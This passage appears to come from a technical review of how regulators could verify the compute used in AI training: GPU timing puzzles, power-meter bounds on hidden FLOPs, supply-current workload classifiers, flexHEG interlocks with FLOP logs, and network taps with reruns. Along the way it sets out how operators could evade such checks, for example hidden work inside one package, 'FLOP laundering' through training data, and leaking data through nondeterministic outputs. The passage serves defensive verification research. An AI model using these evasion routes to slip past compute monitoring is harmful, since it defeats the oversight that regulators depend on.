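Monfared and colleagues tried to do without trusted counters altogether. Their verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, on the principle that a chip busy with other work will respond late. They built four such probes and ran them on a T4, an older NVIDIA data-centre GPU, or an H100:

- On the T4, a search for an input whose hash (a scrambled digest) meets a target, using 1 MB of memory per thread. Luck plays a large part in the solving time, so the verifier needs many samples.
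- Also on the T4, long chains of squarings that the chip must carry out in order. These take a much more predictable time.
- On the H100, puzzles made of products of 32,768 × 32,768 matrices, which occupy the matrix units.
- On the H100, a test of whether a 60 GB block of random data is still in HBM. At random moments up to two minutes apart, the chip has to compute a hash that depends on the block.

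Language models running on the same chip slowed the first three probes. In the hash search and the matrix puzzle, larger models caused longer delays. In the memory test, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the host's memory instead of HBM. A 72-billion-parameter model was too large to share the H100's memory with the block, so part of the block ended up in host memory, and the delay revealed this.

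These are demonstrations more than a finished detector, since Monfared and colleagues set no thresholds and give no rates of false alarms or missed detections. The first three probes used noticeable power and slowed the legitimate work. The memory test barely slowed the work but took up three-quarters of the chip's memory.

None of the probes counts the operator's FLOPs. A late answer shows that another program was using the chip, but that program might have been competing for memory bandwidth or for time on the multiprocessors, and a given delay doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of arithmetic.

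The verifier can count the operations in the matrix puzzle itself. One product takes 7.0 × 10^13 FLOPs, or 71 milliseconds at the H100's peak. The verifier can check it with Freivalds' algorithm, which multiplies the matrices by random vectors. Monfared and colleagues used five rounds, which need about 2,200 times less arithmetic than the product and accept a wrong product with probability at most 1 in 32. In principle, a chip that returned a correct product every 142 milliseconds would have at most half its matrix-unit time left for other work. This would halve the peak-times-time bound, but the puzzle would take up half the chip's matrix-unit time. The method also assumes that the chip under test computed the product. Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on rounding errors, but it identifies only the model of GPU, so another H100 could have answered.

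The memory test may be more useful combined with a link monitor. If the 60 GB block stays in place between challenges, the operator has 20 GB left, and the matrix-multiplication ceiling falls from 100,000 to 50,000 FLOPs per byte. By Avesani and colleagues' estimate of training memory, 20 GB is enough for a BF16 model of roughly 1 to 2.5 billion parameters. To train anything larger, the operator would have to spread the model over several chips or keep part of it in host memory, and either would send more traffic over the links.

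## Power measurement: how much hidden computation an outside meter can rule out

A power meter on a chip's supply cable works from outside the package, like a link monitor, and the operator's software cannot change its reading. Unlike a byte count, it can register computation that sends no data, because all computation uses energy. However, measurements on NVIDIA's A100 suggest that energy limits hidden work only loosely. A meter could miss up to 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could perform in the format the operator declared, or up to 0.059 times as many under strict additional conditions.

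### From energy to operations

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) divide the energy a chip uses over some period into two parts:

E = r × C + E₀

C is the number of operations, r is the average energy per operation, and E₀ is the overhead, such as leakage current and cooling. A verifier who knew r and E₀ could calculate C from the meter's reading.

Power measurement works fairly well when the verifier knows what kind of program ran. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) predicted the energy that NVIDIA's B200 used for matrix calculations. Assuming a fixed energy per FLOP gave an average error of 5.9% and a maximum of 25%. A model that also used counts of the data moved at each level of memory reduced the average error to 0.69%. But those counts came from a profiler, so a verifier who used them would have to trust the chip's own counters.

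*flop around and find out llm training workload size*, a blog post, describes an estimator that calculates training FLOPs from power, memory bandwidth use and traffic between GPUs, as a verifier would need to. The median error was 10.4% on ordinary training runs and about 25% on runs designed to mislead it, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. Memory bandwidth use can't be measured from outside the package, so the estimator also needs a trusted reading from the chip.

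### Why energy per operation varies

Kimpson and colleagues multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices on an A100 in five numeric formats, with two memory arrangements and six kinds of input values. The energy per operation varied 25-fold, from 0.786 picojoules (pJ, or 10⁻¹² joules) for 8-bit integers that were all zero to 19.5 pJ for 32-bit numbers with the input values that used the most energy.

| What varies | Effect on energy per operation |
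|---|---|
| Numeric format | 13.5-fold |
| Input values | 1.88-fold |
| Data in the L2 cache or in HBM | 1.04-fold |
| Supply voltage | about 1.5-fold (assumed) |

The numeric format matters most because numbers with fewer bits need less circuitry per multiplication. The input values matter because transistors use energy when they switch, and a stream of zeros causes little switching. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites an earlier test in which an A100 drew 67% more power and ran about 4% slower when it multiplied random numbers instead of fixed ones, so each operation took about 74% more energy.

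The location of the data made little difference in this experiment because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times. It would matter far more when a language model is decoding. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes that an H100-class chip uses 0.52 pJ per 16-bit FLOP and 11.68 pJ per bit moved to or from HBM. At one useful FLOP per byte, as in decoding for a single user, the total is about 94 pJ per FLOP, nearly all of it for moving data. The 25-fold range therefore applies to large matrix products, and a verifier who doesn't know what kind of work a chip is doing faces a wider range.

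### Two limits on hidden work

Suppose an operator declares how much work a chip did and in which format. Kimpson and colleagues define β as the largest amount of undeclared work consistent with the power readings, divided by the chip's capacity. Capacity is the number of operations the chip could perform over the period at its peak rate in the declared format. They assume that the meter is accurate and that the chip did the declared work, though a power meter can't confirm that the work was done.

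Spare energy sets one limit. The verifier knows only a range for the energy per declared operation, from r_low to r_high, and must accept any reading that honest work at r_high could explain. If the declared work really cost r_low, the difference could have powered something else. Uncertainty about the overhead, ΔE₀, adds to this spare energy. Dividing the total by r_hidden, the least energy a hidden operation can use, gives the maximum number of hidden operations. If the declared work uses a fraction h of the chip's capacity, then as a share of that capacity

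energy limit = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔE₀ / (r_hidden × capacity)

The other limit is machine time. The declared work occupies the chip for at least a fraction h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else:

time limit = (1 − h) × γ

Here γ is the chip's peak rate in the hidden work's format divided by its peak rate in the declared format. β is the smaller of the two limits. More declared work raises the energy limit, because there is more energy to be uncertain about, but lowers the time limit. β is therefore largest at the intermediate level of declared work where the two limits are equal.

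β can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared format and hidden work may use a faster one. An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit formats and 624 trillion in 8-bit integers, so γ can be 2. If declared 16-bit work takes up 40% of the chip's time, the remaining 60% is enough for 1.2 times its 16-bit capacity in 8-bit operations.

Peak throughput differs more between number formats on newer chips. NVIDIA lists Blackwell Ultra's peak as 5,000 TFLOP/s in FP8 and 15,000 in NVFP4, a ratio of 3. Rubin's NVFP4 peak is almost 9 times its BF16 peak. The time limit is therefore looser on these chips, although the energy limit may be the smaller of the two. Kimpson and colleagues measured only A100s, so their values of β may not apply to newer hardware.

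### A chip that is 40% occupied

Suppose declared 16-bit work uses 40% of an A100's capacity and any hidden work is also 16-bit, so γ is 1. Kimpson and colleagues measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per declared 16-bit operation and at least 0.76 picojoules per hidden one. The overhead was uncertain by 41 watts.

1. The declared work averages 0.4 × 312, or 125 TFLOP/s.
2. It needs between 137 and 273 watts, so 136 watts could be spare.
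3. Uncertainty about the overhead raises the spare power to 177 watts.
4. At 0.76 pJ per operation, 177 watts could support 233 TFLOP/s, or 75% of the chip's capacity.
5. The declared work leaves at most 60% of the chip's time free, which limits hidden work to 60% of capacity.

The time limit is smaller, so β is 0.60. In an hour, the chip could perform up to 6.7 × 10^17 hidden FLOPs, which is 1.5 times the declared total. The power meter doesn't help here, because the verifier could have calculated the time limit from the declaration and the chip's specifications.

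The meter does help when the chip has less declared work. At 20% occupancy, the energy limit is 0.46 and the time limit is 0.80. On a chip declared idle, the only spare energy comes from uncertainty about the overhead, and β falls to 0.17.

### What extra checks achieve

With declared 16-bit work and hidden 8-bit integer work, β peaks at 1.16 when the declared work uses 42% of capacity. The true total could then be almost four times the declared total, far outside the European Commission's 30% margin. This worst case already assumes that the verifier has checked the declared format.

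The calculation may overstate how much undeclared work an operator could hide, because it assumes the value most favourable to the operator at every step. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested real programs. They showed that a chip could do undeclared work equal to at least 0.41 of its capacity without using more energy than honest work might. So for the A100 with the format checked, the true maximum lies between 0.41 and 1.16 of capacity.

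They then calculated how much extra information or assumptions would lower the 1.16. Each row of the table includes the conditions in the rows above it.

| Condition | Effect on the calculation | Largest β |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier has checked the declared format | Declared operations cost 1.10–2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
| The verifier reruns the declared work and measures its energy | The uncertainty falls to 0.05 pJ per operation | 0.34 |
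| Hidden work resembles two measured language-model workloads | The minimum cost of a hidden operation rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip already in use | Uncertainty about the overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Rerunning the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed and voltage at which the operator ran it. Otherwise, β stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues write that no method of independently determining the clock speed is ready for use. They suggest that an antenna near the rack might detect it, but did not test this. The uncertainty of 0.05 pJ is an assumption based on differences of 2–3% between A100s of the same model. A verifier using a different kind of chip could face a larger error.

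The largest improvement after that comes from assuming that the hidden work uses real data. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros, which is no use to an operator who wants to train or run a model. Operations on real data used 2.54 and 3.21 pJ each in the two workloads that Kimpson and colleagues built from a layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B. They took the statistical lower limit of the smaller figure, 2.53 pJ, as the minimum. They do not claim that all useful computation needs this much energy, so a more efficient program would raise β again.

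A simpler condition is that the hidden work uses a 16-bit format, which they consider likely for training a frontier model. β then falls from 1.16 to 0.66 if the verifier reruns nothing, or to 0.23 if the verifier can rerun the declared work under the conditions above.

These differences would matter for a legal threshold. A thousand A100s can perform up to 8.1 × 10^23 16-bit FLOPs in 30 days. If each chip had its own meter, a β of 1.16 would allow 9.4 × 10^23 hidden operations, while a β of 0.059 would allow 4.8 × 10^22, about half of the lower European threshold of 10^23.

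A real data centre would probably be harder to measure. The experiments read energy from the A100's own counter, with an assumed error of 5%, while an external meter would also include losses from power conversion and perhaps the energy used for cooling. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't control the chip's clock speed, so they did not measure the full effect of voltage. They also do not extend the bound to many chips behind one meter, where the operator could choose how to divide the declared work among them.

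### The same bound for a byte count

Kimpson and colleagues do not analyse link traffic, so the following calculation is not theirs, but it applies their reasoning to a byte count. The time limit stays the same. The equivalent of the energy limit is

traffic limit = spare bytes / (q × capacity)

where the spare bytes are those that the declared work might not have needed, and q is the smallest number of link bytes a hidden operation requires. For power, the corresponding minimum was 0.51 pJ. For traffic, it is zero, because a chip can keep multiplying matrices it already holds. The traffic limit therefore disappears, leaving

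β for a byte count = (1 − h) × γ

For the chip that is 40% occupied, with hidden work in the same format, this gives 0.60, the same as the power meter gives. Adding the declared 40% gives 100% of capacity, which is just the peak rate multiplied by time, so the byte count has not ruled out any hidden computation.

The table compares the two measurements for an A100 when both declared and hidden work are in 16-bit formats. The third column assumes the verifier knows the clock speed and can rerun the declared work and match its energy use to within 0.05 pJ per operation.

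| Declared work, share of capacity | β, power meter | β, power meter and rerun | β, byte count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Rerunning the declared work does not improve the byte-count bound, because even if the verifier could predict every declared byte, hidden work on data inside the package would need no bytes beyond the declared ones. On a busy chip, all three bounds are equal because little time is left for hidden work.

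Traffic can again limit hidden work if the verifier can establish that the work must use the links. Suppose an H100's declared work sends 1 TB in an hour and the verifier can predict this to within 1%, which leaves 10 GB unexplained. At the earlier ratio of about 197,000 FLOPs per byte for ordinary data-parallel training, 10 GB corresponds to 2.0 × 10^15 FLOPs, or less than 0.1% of the chip's BF16 capacity for that hour. With DiLoCo and 500 steps between exchanges, the same 10 GB corresponds to 9.8 × 10^17 FLOPs, or 28%. If a model trains entirely within one package, the unexplained traffic sets no useful limit. The verifier would therefore need evidence about the size of the hidden model and how the operator had divided it among chips.

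### Recognizing work from supply current

Rapid changes in a chip's current can reveal what kind of work it is doing, even though total energy cannot. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cables of an H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it was not trained on. Training was especially recognizable when the chip updated the model's weights, because this step mostly moves data and draws less power than the surrounding arithmetic. The detection rate was lower against the most difficult of four disguises, with a 95% confidence interval of 48–88%. Adding a test for the weight update raised the detection rate to at least 98%.

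The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) needs no examples of training. It learns the normal pattern of current from recordings of the declared work and raises an alarm when the current differs from that pattern. In a test on one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3 seconds and one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If the recordings are incomplete or include training, the monitor can miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed, so inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and test the monitor with known examples.

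Neither study estimates the number of operations. Both used features of the current that do not depend on its overall strength, and the probe could not detect the steady part, so it could not measure total energy. An alarm in Kimpson's system means only that the chip did something undeclared. It would sound for training, an undeclared scientific program, or a training run that discarded every update.

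Most of this evidence comes from single chips. For whole data centres, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated power readings and looked for the regular rhythm of training steps. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. It has not yet been tested on measurements from a real facility, and it also detects a pattern rather than measuring the amount of computation.

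Identifying the work can still make a power-based bound more useful by reducing the hours a verifier has to check. In the earlier example of a thousand H100s, a classifier left about 22,000 chip-hours unexplained, enough for 7.8 × 10^22 FLOPs at peak speed. If the A100's same-format maximum of 0.66 also held for the H100, and the declared inference ran during those hours, power readings would lower the limit on hidden work to about 5.1 × 10^22 FLOPs.

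## Design proposals: combining link monitoring with a count made elsewhere

Several groups have designed systems that would use the links to show which chips contributed to a model and get the number of operations from another source. The most detailed design puts a tamper-resistant monitor on every accelerator. Such monitors could add up the FLOPs used to train a model on a million chips, provided each monitor already has a count for its own chip. Other designs record traffic so that a verifier can rerun samples of the work on trusted chips. By late 2026, parts of these systems existed, but no one had built a complete one.

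### A monitor on the data path

Petrie and Aarne call their design flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure that surrounds both the processor and the accelerator. The processor is a small computer that checks what the accelerator does and signs statements about it. Depending on the version, the enclosure either retains signs of tampering for an inspector to find or permanently disables the accelerator when someone breaks in.

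In the strongest version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the accelerator pass through an interlock, a component that the guarantee processor controls. Unlike a passive link monitor, the interlock can stop data, or encrypt it so that only approved accelerators can read it. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take arithmetic equal to about 3% of the chip's 8-bit peak, so the interlock would need dedicated circuits.

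They consider the network adapter the most promising place for an interlock that outsiders could add to existing servers, because operators can already replace it with another company's. But NVLink traffic does not go through the network adapter, so in a rack where NVLink joins 72 accelerators, interlocks on the adapters would miss most of the traffic between them. The enclosure would then have to surround the whole rack, and the monitors would have to treat the rack as one very large accelerator.

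Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is unknown. This weakness may be acceptable in a treaty that only needs to expose large violations, since breaking into thousands of enclosures without an inspector noticing is much harder than breaking into one.

### Adding up operations across accelerators

The FLOPs behind a trained model include those of every accelerator whose output could have influenced it. In the flexHEG design, each interlock keeps a log with a separate count for each of these accelerators:

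1. The operator switches every accelerator off and on again, which erases any data left in its memory.
2. Each interlock gives itself a new session ID and sets its own FLOP count to zero.
3. As the accelerator works, the interlock updates that count.
4. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock puts a copy of its entire log in front.
5. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators missing from its own log. Where both logs list the same accelerator, it keeps the higher count.

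Petrie and Aarne use an example to show why the interlocks need separate counts. Accelerator A performs 2,000 FLOPs and sends the result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back.

| Event | Log with separate counts | One running total |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOPs | A's log: A 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 | B: 3,000 |
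| A receives B's result | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 | A: 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 |

The correct answer is 3,000. With one running total, A adds its own 2,000 FLOPs a second time, because nothing in the number 3,000 indicates that they are already part of it. If A and B kept exchanging messages without doing more work, the total would reach 233,000 after the tenth message. Keeping the higher of two running totals would undercount. If A and B worked independently and both sent their results to a third accelerator, it would record 2,000 FLOPs instead of 3,000.

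Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, so a log of a million sources takes up about 30 MB. Petrie and Aarne consider this small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators usually exchange, which is true for gradients. In the earlier example of tensor parallelism, however, an accelerator sent only about 50 MB per all-reduce, so a 30 MB log would add 60%. With 10,000 sources, the log takes up 280 KB and adds less than 1%. Larger clusters could combine groups of accelerators into single entries, as Petrie and Aarne suggest.

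An accelerator may begin sending a result before it has finished computing it, so the log at the front of the message would be out of date by the end. The interlock therefore adds an allowance to the count in advance and halts the transfer if the accelerator exceeds it. An H100 that takes a tenth of a second to send its data could perform at most 9.9 × 10^13 FLOPs in BF16 in that time. The errors don't build up from one message to the next, because the receiver keeps the highest count for each source instead of adding the counts together. Across 10,000 accelerators, the allowances come to about 10^18 FLOPs, which is negligible against a threshold of 10^25.

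The log also has to include the network switches that add up numbers from several accelerators. These switches need to read the data, so they would need their own guarantee processors.

The final sum covers all work that could have influenced the model. It will be too high if an accelerator did unrelated work after its last reset. It can also leave out work that produced no message, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic training examples.

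### Data from outside the cluster

Training data comes from outside, and an operator could hide the results of an earlier training run in it. The new log would then leave out the operations from that run. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering". Their interlock adds a log entry for any outside data, recording its size and its hash, a short digest that identifies it. The operator then has to account for the entry in one of two ways.

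One is an audit, in which an auditor inspects the data, perhaps by sampling it, and confirms, for example, that people wrote it. A trillion tokens of text at four bytes each take up 4 TB, so the 70 GB of weights in an earlier example would make up just under 2% of the data. An auditor who looked at 300 random pieces would almost certainly find some of the weights, but might not recognize them if the operator had disguised them as text.

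The other is a delay: the operator has to show that the same hash existed some months earlier, for instance in a public blockchain. Suppose the rules limit a run to 10^26 FLOPs and outside data must be three months old. Petrie and Aarne calculate that an operator who wanted to reach 10^27 by starting each run from the previous run's results would need at least 30 months.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of a few seconds might be enough to discourage operators from secretly combining simultaneous runs. This seems too optimistic for training methods that synchronize rarely. With DiLoCo's interval of 24 steps and the 6.2-second steps of the Llama example, replicas exchange data every two and a half minutes. A five-second delay would slow them by about 3%, or less if they kept training while they waited.

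Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation. The interlock would still log them, so that an operator could not bring in a whole model a little at a time.

### Where the local count comes from

The procedure starts with each interlock having a count of the FLOPs its own accelerator has performed. Petrie and Aarne assume this count is available, and suggest that it could come from performance counters, the kernel code or power use. The total can be no more accurate than that source. For large jobs in a known format, counters can be well within the European Commission's 30% margin if the operator cannot alter the readings. Power use gives a much looser limit. The links add a record of which accelerator's work went into which result.

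That record is valuable even when the local count is very crude. Suppose a data centre runs ten separate jobs for thirty days, each on a thousand H100s. Multiplying peak rate by time gives a limit of 2.6 × 10^25 BF16 FLOPs for the whole site, which is above the European threshold for systemic risk. If the logs show that no data passed between the jobs, the earlier limit of 2.6 × 10^24 for a thousand H100s applies to each model, and this is below the threshold even when doubled for FP8. The interlocks need only a clock and the chip's specifications to calculate this limit.

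The log would also expose a false description of a site. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who says 80% of a data centre's computing is for inference when the whole site is training one model. The finished model's log would list every accelerator at the site.

### Commands and kernel code

A monitor that can read the traffic, not just measure its length, might be able to produce the local count itself. The host processor sends the accelerator its kernels and then a short command each time one should run. Together, these can reveal the sizes of the matrices and the numeric format. After reading about a kilobyte describing the multiplication of two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, the monitor would add 8.8 × 10^12 FLOPs to the count.

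Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator runs about ten kernels per second, which would add 10 KB per second to the record. The true rate could be much higher. At its peak, an H100 can multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in 0.14 milliseconds. That is about 7,000 matrix multiplications per second, which would add 7 MB per second to the record. But most entries would be repetitions, so a monitor used only to count FLOPs could keep a tally instead.

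The operations in some kernels are hard to count in advance, because a kernel can contain a loop whose length depends on the data. No general method can determine from a program's code whether it will ever stop. An operator could use such a kernel to start an hour of arithmetic with one command. The monitor could reject these kernels, or count them as if the chip worked at its peak rate for as long as they ran.

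Engineers have built related checks for security. According to *WADJET* (2026), a system called gVirt inspects commands as programs submit them to a GPU, and another called Honeycomb validates GPU programs before they run. Both depend on trusted software on the server, which an operator controls. *WADJET* instead uses separate logic that holds back each job until the whole job has been verified, and it requires no changes to the accelerator. It was designed for accelerators on small programmable chips, so it is a precedent for the idea rather than a data-centre product.

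The verifier has to trust the accelerator to carry out the commands it receives and to take none from elsewhere. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors, so this includes trusting the firmware on those processors. Encrypting the host link would hide the commands from a passive monitor, but an interlock that held the keys could still read them.

### Declared computation graphs

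The operator could instead give the verifier a compute graph, which lists each operation the chips perform, the size of its inputs, and where the data comes from and goes next. The guarantee processor can add up the FLOPs directly from this list.

If the operator declares the whole plan in advance, the guarantee processor can check it before the run starts. This works for a fixed sequence of operations but not for mixture-of-experts models, where each token's route depends on its content. For these models, Petrie and Aarne propose that the operator declare each operation as it happens.

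The graph gives information that a byte count doesn't, including the layout, the number of tokens per step and the interval between exchanges. The monitor can use it to predict how many bytes should cross each link, and a mismatch would be evidence that the declaration is false. A match is much weaker evidence that it is true because, as in the earlier examples, an operator could process far more tokens per step than declared and still send gradients of the same size. The step would take longer, so the monitor would also have to check the step's duration against the chip's speed.

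Encryption does little harm to this comparison, which needs only message lengths, though the monitor could no longer confirm that a message contained gradients.

### Recomputing random results

The guarantee processor can check whether the declared arithmetic took place by repeating a small, random part of it. Each entry in the product of two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices depends on one row of the first and one column of the second, so checking an entry takes 32,768 FLOPs. The full product takes 270 million times as many. If 1% of the entries are wrong, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

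Freivalds' algorithm, which Monfared and colleagues used in their matrix puzzle, tests the whole product at once. It needs little arithmetic but has to read all three matrices, which total 1.6 GB in BF16. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a module that checks an untrusted GPU's products in this way. The paper gives an effective bandwidth of 25 GB/s for a separate device on PCIe and 290 GB/s for a path on the die itself. At 25 GB/s, reading the matrices takes 64 milliseconds, during which an H100 could finish seven such products, so the device could test about one in seven. The on-die path would be fast enough to test them all.

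Unlike byte counts alone, recomputation can support a lower bound on FLOPs. A correct product of new matrices is good evidence that some chip did the multiplication. The checker must ensure that the matrices are new, because an operator could otherwise store one result and present it repeatedly. The test gives no upper bound, since a chip can return correct answers and spend its remaining time on other work.

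The checker also has to read the accelerator's real memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might falsify reads over PCIe, because the data passes through several components. They also note that NVIDIA's confidential computing, as of 2025, stopped other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly. Unless NVIDIA made an exception for the checker, an operator could block the test by turning that protection on.

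### Recording traffic for a later rerun

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving most of the checking away from the operator's chips. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data, including kernels, that passes between racks, servers or possibly individual accelerators. Trusted computers would then compare the sample with the traffic the declared work should have produced. Separately, trusted chips would rerun random segments of the declared work and check whether the results approximately match.

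A rerun can also supply the count. The verifier controls the chips used for the rerun, so the operator cannot alter their performance counters. The verifier can measure the hardware FLOPs in one training step and multiply by the number of steps. The result includes recomputation, which an operator might leave out of a declaration. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator declaring 10^25 FLOPs for a run in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. That 50% gap would exceed the 30% margin if the declaration was meant to cover hardware FLOPs.

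Baker and colleagues expect external devices to leave fairly large errors, so they recommend them for agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing. Taps that see every exchange between chips would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chip. High precision might also require one device per accelerator, and NVIDIA was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If the traffic is encrypted, the taps are useful only if the operator shares the keys.

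Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put their device at the edge of the data centre, where there is far less traffic:

1. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing cannot carry one either.
2. It hashes the contents and sends the verifier only the hashes.
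3. The operator stores the contents.
4. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data.
5. A separate secure cluster reruns the declared model on the stored inputs and checks that the outputs match.

Optical splitters give each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends, so the two sides do not have to agree on a chip they both trust. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

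Cankaya and colleagues put the cost of storage at under 1% of the cost of the data centre. They calculate that, for 100,000 GPUs that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, the operator would have to keep at most 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. Most of this volume is formatting, because a chatbot service may add about 200 bytes of it to each token. A monitor that assumed four bytes per token would overestimate the number of tokens, and so the FLOPs, fiftyfold. A rerun avoids this error because it uses the tokens themselves.

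Encryption is a problem here only if the operator lacks the keys. An operator who has the keys can store them with the data and supply them for the rerun. Some forms of confidential computing hide the keys even from the operator. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* explains that nobody may then be able to decrypt the recorded traffic afterwards.

### Hidden work that sends nothing out

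These recordings cannot prove that a chip did no undeclared work on data it already held. What they can rule out depends on where the taps are. A tap on every accelerator's links would expose a hidden training run spread over many packages, because the declared work would not account for its gradients, but it would miss a run that fits inside one package.

Taps higher up in the network miss more traffic. According to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Google connects more than 9,000 of its accelerators in a single pod, and an entire frontier training run could finish inside one without sending any traffic through a tap between pods. Nine thousand H100s at 40% of their BF16 peak would reach 10^25 FLOPs in about a month. But many of the links inside a rack are copper cables, which are much harder to tap than optical fibre. A device on a copper link has to receive and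 retransmit the signal, and would probably require the manufacturer's help.

Cankaya and colleagues write that their gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving and does not directly prevent the work itself. They also argue that enough successful reruns would show that the cluster had no time for anything else. This holds only if the declared work fills the chips' time, and that work may use only a small part of their arithmetic capacity. They base their figure of 2,000 tokens per second on DeepSeek's service. With DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters, this rate takes 148 TFLOP/s, or 15% of an H100's BF16 peak. The other 85%, across 100,000 GPUs, is enough for 10^25 FLOPs in 33 hours.

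The actual capacity for hidden work is smaller, because generating tokens keeps the chip's memory busy even when its arithmetic units are idle. The verifier could measure how much smaller by timing the rerun on identical hardware. Without that measurement, hidden work is limited by the same spare machine time that limits β for a power meter on a busy chip.

Stopping results at the gateway is also difficult. Chips can produce slightly different outputs when they repeat the same calculation, so the rerun has to tolerate small differences. An operator could use those differences to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity at 0.1 bits per token, or 40 megabits per second for 200,000 busy GPUs, which is enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. Software that always produces the same output for the same calculation could remove most of this capacity. Even then,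 an operator could probably send out the useful result of a hidden computation if it were only a few bits long.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya suggests an addition that would limit how long hidden work can continue. It resembles Monfared and colleagues' memory test, but the random data fills all of a pod's memory. If the pod answers correctly and on time, its memory had no room for anything else, so any hidden model has been erased. Filling the accelerators' and hosts' memory would take tens of minutes, and filling the solid-state drives would take hours.

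Regular wipes combined with a tap give an upper bound on hidden training without a counter. If the verifier wipes a pod of 256 H100s once a week, and no hidden model can leave through the tap between wipes, then no hidden training run can build on more than a week's work, which is at most 1.5 × 10^23 FLOPs in BF16. This holds only if the tap lets almost no hidden data through. At 0.1 bits per token and 2,000 tokens per second on each GPU, the pod could leak 3.9 GB in a week, enough for a BF16 model of almost 2 billion parameters. The operator could then reload the model after the wipe by hiding it in ordinary input.

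### What people have built

The individual parts are much further along than the systems that would combine them.

| Part | State in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|
| Taps that copy and timestamp traffic on fibre | In commercial use at up to 400 gigabits per second, including at the German stock exchange |
| Device that removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing | Research prototype on a programmable network switch |
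| Gateway that cleans and hashes all traffic | Software simulation at about 39 megabits per second |
| Guarantee processor that measures power | Prototype |
| Memory wiping for AI verification | First experiments |
| Interlock with a FLOP log | Design on paper |
| Automatic comparison of traffic between accelerators with declared work | Open research problem |

Under Cankaya and colleagues' assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would need a gateway about 8,000 times as fast as the simulated one. They expect ordinary programmable hardware to close the gap, and the stock exchange's equipment makes that plausible. It is less clear that a gateway would withstand a state trying to defeat it, because no one has yet attacked a working one. The supply-current monitor does less, but Kimpson tested it against five evasion strategies on a real GPU.

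FlexHEG would take longer. Petrie and Aarne thought in April 2025 that an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million might deploy it within two to four years if it proved easy to add to existing hardware. They estimated that if manufacturers had to build it into their chips, those chips would replace unmonitored ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work.
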